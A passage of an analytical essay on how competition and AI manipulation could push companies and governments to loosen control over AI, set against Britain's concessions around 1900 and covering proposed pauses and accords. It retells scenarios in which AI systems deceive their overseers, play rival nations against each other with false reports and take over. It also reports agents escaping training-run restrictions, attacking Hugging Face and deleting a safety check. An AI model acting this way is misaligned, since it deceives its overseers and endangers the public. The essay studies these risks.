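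Governments might also worry that a rival will make a deal with an AI system, even if no system has offered one. In AI 2027, American intelligence agencies fear that an AI system could escape and "ally with a foreign adversary for protection". Nobody knows how to prevent this, so officials and the company agree on emergency shutdown systems for the data centres.

### When a system plays rivals against one another

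In the ending where the committee keeps Agent-4, that model designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is very good at office politics, and it arranges for the committee to see evidence that it deserves more autonomy and nothing that would alarm them. It also shows how it could help win the arms race with China. The committee gives it more freedom, at a time when DeepCent is three months behind. China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President refuses because America is winning.

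In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China's AI is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells its own government the same about America. Both governments speed up their military programmes and put AI systems in charge of building new factories, which helps make both warnings come true. American commanders also set aside their reluctance to take people out of the loop.

In 2029 the two countries agree to stop, and to replace both AI systems with a new one that those systems have proposed and designed. The new system is supposed to help both nations flourish. Instead it serves the old systems' aims, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

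In this story, people loosen control over AI mostly to keep up with their rivals. The commanders think Agent-5 is on their side, so they don't know that they are meeting an opponent's demands. But the race would not have led them to loosen control so far without Agent-5's false reports.

The newer scenario has a clearer concession. After Agent-4 has spread to other countries, it and Deep-2, China's system, control many weapons and have encouraged hostility towards the United States. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war if American AI development continues. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They offer Elara-3 a bargain that would leave Earth alone and divide the rest of the universe, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3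 to look after for the United States and its allies.

The American side would probably win an open conflict, so the two systems are asking for more than their strength justifies. They expect Elara-3 to accept because a war would kill many people and because it would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. The White House learns the terms and agrees because it sees no alternative. The governments that gave Agent-4 and Deep-2 their power hear only about a treaty to limit AI.

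These are stories, and their writers chose the assumptions that make them work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the newer scenario, says its events seem a little too fast and too optimistic to him. He still takes them seriously because similar things often happen when his group runs exercises in which people play out such a crisis. The AI Futures Project also says that 2027 is not its median forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI, although the team considered it the single most likely year when the first scenario came out.

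The scenarios are most useful for showing what an AI system would need to exploit rivals. It would need private contact with decision-makers on both sides, or with another system that had such contact. The rivals would have to trust its reports about each other more than they trusted each other. Governments that could check these reports independently would be much harder to manipulate.

### Competitive loosening

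Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Companies will hand decisions about investment, suppliers and resources to AI systems if the systems decide faster and better than people. A company that insists on close human supervision will lose business to companies that don't. States face a similar choice, because a country that relies on people for its defence or its economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI.

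Kulveit and colleagues think this matters because governments and markets now need people. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. An economy that ran on AI could free many more governments from this dependence.

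People who ceded control might still be prosperous at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this outcome, in which people keep their wealth but lose their influence, from a worse one in which they can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that making each AI system do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent it.

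The newer scenario shows how such pressure might build. OpenBrain lets its model reason in a form that people can't read, because this is more efficient, and NeuroMorph quickly does the same. A third company, Elaris Labs, tries this but finds that bad behaviour becomes harder to catch, so it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text. As it falls further behind, it looks for a way to use the unreadable kind safely, and adopts it after borrowing NeuroMorph's research. Elaris makes this change because it is losing ground to its rivals, and it doesn't have to trust its model any more than before to do so.

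However, competition can also reward caution, because customers punish visible accidents. Elaris had held back partly because customers valued its reputation for reliability. When a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. But competition also gives NeuroMorph a reason not to spend too long looking for hidden problems, and it soon starts using a new model internally, though it cannot rule out that the misbehaviour has merely become harder to see.

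*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because if progress stalled for several years, or governments interrupted it, regulators and courts would have time to respond, and companies would gain less by ceding control first. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on AI systems outperforming people at almost everything, so it applies less to companies whose staff still do much of the work.

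### What has happened so far?

No company or government is publicly known to have given an AI system resources, permissions or protection because the system had threatened harm or withheld its help. In June 2025 Redwood Research described deals with scheming systems as "just an idea". It also mentioned that people are building a record of keeping their promises to AI systems, but that is very different from yielding to one under pressure. A secret bargain is possible, though there is no evidence of one.

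In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rewrote its policy on dangerous AI. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The developer in the invented example also thinks stopping is worthwhile only if it can stay ahead.

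This is a clear case of competitive loosening, because Anthropic tied its own restraint to its rivals' progress. But the change was to what the company promises, and it doesn't show what the company would do in a particular emergency. It also didn't give any AI system something it had sought.

In July 2026, after an incident that alarmed people inside and outside the AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down by itself, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted the government to set rules for all of them.

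OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did stop some of its work by itself two months later. On 20 September 2026 an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got round the internet restrictions on a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, when agents probed American government websites.

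OpenAI also gave up the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation during tests. OpenAI took both steps while competing with several other companies, so competition does not always make a developer carry on.

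But OpenAI's situation was easier to judge than the committee's in AI 2027. OpenAI had seen its agents break through restrictions, whereas the committee had only disputed signs that Agent-4 might be hiding something. OpenAI also said that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It accepted a delay of unknown length, but did not commit to replacing a model and losing its place in the race.

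## How well does the British comparison fit AI, and what would ease the pressure to concede?

When OpenAI paused some of its work in September 2026, it gave up time it also needed to compete with its rivals. Britain faced a similar choice around 1900, because a fleet sent to fight the Americans could not also have guarded the Channel.

### Where the comparison holds

Anthropic made a similar choice that November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. More than 100 others will follow, including people who lead its work on making models more capable. These staff can't do both jobs at once.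 Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

The comparison also holds for concessions that look small at the time. Lansdowne judged each American demand separately, and AI developers may judge permissions the same way. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with research and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He calls the latter "dangerous and ill-advised", but there are many small steps between the two, and each one saves time. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. Most of these steps are competitive loosening, since nobody has shown that the systems want them. But developers still have reason to consider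 the steps together, because Fearon's result is that a small first demand is no sign that the demands will stop early.

A concession may also harm people other than those who make it. Venezuela and Canada bore much of the loss when Britain gave way to the United States. Similarly, if a company gives an AI system too much freedom, people outside the company could suffer most of the harm. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm a concession can do.

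### Where it breaks down

Britain made concessions to save its forces for other threats. Conceding to the United States let it bring ships home from Halifax, but the Americans did not help it patrol the North Sea. By contrast, a company that gives an AI system more freedom gets faster research, which strengthens the company against its rivals, so it has a reason to give that freedom even when the system poses no threat. The closest British equivalent is the 1902 alliance with Japan, which gave Britain help against Russia in the Far East, but by 1937 the Chiefs of Staff were planning for a war with Japan.

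AI companies also build the systems they might have to concede to. Britain could not control what the Americans wanted or slow the growth of their navy, whereas a developer can retrain a model, restrict it or delay its successor. That gives developers a better option than Britain had, if they use it early enough. But the need to keep ahead of rivals pushes them to keep building these systems and discourages them from restricting or delaying them.

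British ministers could also treat their challengers as separate powers, so giving way to the Americans left Britain freer to resist the French. This would not work if copies of one AI system served several rivals and pursued the same aims everywhere, because a concession to one copy would help them all. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective", in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Those agents all worked for one company, so their behavior is evidence that copies can act together, but not that copies working for rival companies or governments would.

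The largest difference may be speed. The United States signed the canal treaty in 1901 and opened the canal in 1914, so Britain had thirteen years to adjust. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His company sells such systems, and his forecast could easily be wrong. But even a much slower change would leave little time to correct a mistake. After Lansdowne refused the Senate's terms, he took more than eight months to reach the second canal treaty, which is longer than one American AI company usually leads the next.

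In Powell's work on commitment problems, a sudden gain in strength also makes bargains hardest to keep. A company would then be more like the Czechs after they gave up their forts than Britain after the Alaska boundary settlement.

### Settling with the rivals first

Between 1902 and 1907 Britain reduced the number of powers it might have to fight by allying with Japan and settling with France and Russia. AI companies and governments could try something similar by agreeing to slow down together, so that each could check a dangerous system without losing the race.

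The invented example of the developer with a three-month lead shows why this might or might not work. Replacing the suspect model takes six months. Suppose the rival agrees to stop for the same six months, and that both sides value their own victory equally. The table shows what each side can expect if a safe win is worth 100, a safe win by the other side 60 and a disaster 0.

| What happens | The developer expects | The rival expects |
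|---|---|---|
| Neither stops | 90 | 54 |
| Both stop | 98 | About 59 |
| The developer stops, and the rival secretly carries on | About 63 | About 84 |

Both sides do better if both pause than if neither does. The developer has no reason to cheat, because it would rather win with a safer model, but the rival has a strong reason to, because the pause is the rival's best chance to take the lead.

The developer could otherwise pay the model to cooperate, which was worth 92, so it should choose the joint pause only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that the rival will stop. Inspectors could provide that confidence. The developer could also offer the rival something it would lose by cheating, such as access to the developer's technology. With these numbers, the offer would have to make a win by the developer worth about 85 to the rival, up from 60.

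Britain's agreements worked partly by giving France and Russia something to lose. France got a free hand in Morocco, and Russia got a sphere of influence in northern Persia. An agreement that only froze the current order of the AI race would be much less attractive to whoever was behind.

A joint pause could also be more useful than the delay Britain gained at Munich. Britain spent the following year building fighters, but Germany was arming too. If companies kept studying a system without making it more capable, only the companies would gain from the delay. This depends on them actually holding back, however, and Amodei proposes slower progress, which he expects will "still seem fast".

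### What have the companies agreed to?

The idea of a joint pause dates back at least to the early days of GPT-4, when *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers coordinate pauses based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

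OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed it, as did about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. The statement doesn't bind the companies to do anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that its careful wording made the danger sound like an ordinary engineering problem.

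#### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not back any particular policy. Amodei admits some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement mentioned antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

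In October Anthropic gave this access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined passages. METR can object publicly if it thinks a removal is unjustified.

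Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is checking the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, although Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires them to hold no shares in the company.

This is the most substantial of the new arrangements, because outsiders can now compare what a company does with what it promises. But METR only checks and reports, and it cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model.

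#### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up a board committee to oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the companies do not have to use the same tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the promises limits how fast a company may develop its next model. The companies could use their regular meetings to discuss such limits, but so far they have only agreed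 to talk about standards.

#### Anthropic's speed limit

By late November Amodei was asking for a law, on the grounds that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. His principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also include compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators.

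Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, mentions how much shorter this is than the one Amodei wants in law. Safety research is exempt. Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if its rivals pulled ahead.

A law would be harder to drop. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, and he could veto a bill. State politicians have also pressed the companies. In early September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

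### What have the United States and China agreed to?

On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day in almost the same words (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

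Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

The two governments have therefore promised to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow down. The channel could still be useful, because an AI system would find it harder to deceive a government that could ask its rival directly and believed the answer.

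### Can anyone check that a rival has slowed down?

When Germany promised in 1935 to limit its fleet, Britain could monitor its shipbuilding, because warships take years to build and are hard to hide. AI training is harder to monitor, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. The employees acknowledged in their July statement that the world lacks the technical tools to manage the pace of AI.

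Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for a government, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One Reuters source said Anthropic later became more flexible. In December thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access had not been fully kept, partly because of concerns about trade secrets.

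METR's arrangement also covers only Anthropic. In the invented example, the developer needed to know whether its rival had stopped, so each company would have to admit evaluators the others trusted. China is a harder problem still, because no evaluators have comparable access there and neither government has publicly offered it.

### What if only some of them slow down?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI developers that it is too risky for any company to slow down alone. Anthropic tested this in a small way by delaying its next model. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing advanced models, with Anthropic releasing two in November before putting further general releases on hold.

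Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would reduce misuse by customers but do little to ease the pressure to concede, because companies would still be racing to use their best systems in their own research.

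The leading company can also gain from slowing everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race could lead to terrible results, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. In the invented example, a joint pause leaves the leader in front, which supports his suspicion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI company, argues that rules for the largest companies would let them write the regulations and shut out newcomers. Amodei wants his proposed law to cover only the most advanced developers, so small companies would be exempt until they caught up.

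Amodei says that an American pause would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Yet he hopes a slowdown will gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a delay that long would use up the whole lead. American companies could gain a few months by agreeing among themselves, but the rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down.

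Amodei would do the latter by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would advance the technology very far by itself. If he is right, the companies have room for a longer delay.

Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. If a worldwide ban were enforced, nobody would build such systems, so nobody would have to concede to them. But a ban would require even more trust between rivals than a slowdown, since one secret violation could give the violator a decisive advantage.

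### Would a settlement only move the rivalry?

Britain's agreements with France and Russia did not commit it to fight beside them, but they brought it closer to one of Europe's two blocs, and it joined the war on that side in 1914. The German naval programme had also pushed Britain in that direction, so the agreements were not the only cause. But settling with France and Russia had led Britain to see Germany as more dangerous and Germany to see Britain as more hostile.

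Coordination among companies in democratic countries could have a similar effect on China, especially if the United States also restricts China's supply of chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude it from setting the rules. The newspaper has its own reasons for saying so, but the plan does offer China very little. France and Russia each got something they wanted, whereas Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

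The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for a slowdown it could verify. This would be a grand bargain of the kind Frendem and colleagues describe, in which China would get chips only while it kept to the slowdown. It would carry the same risk as Munich, because the chips would leave China's AI companies stronger if the bargain failed. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the restrictions on advanced chips would continue, although the United States already licenses some sales.
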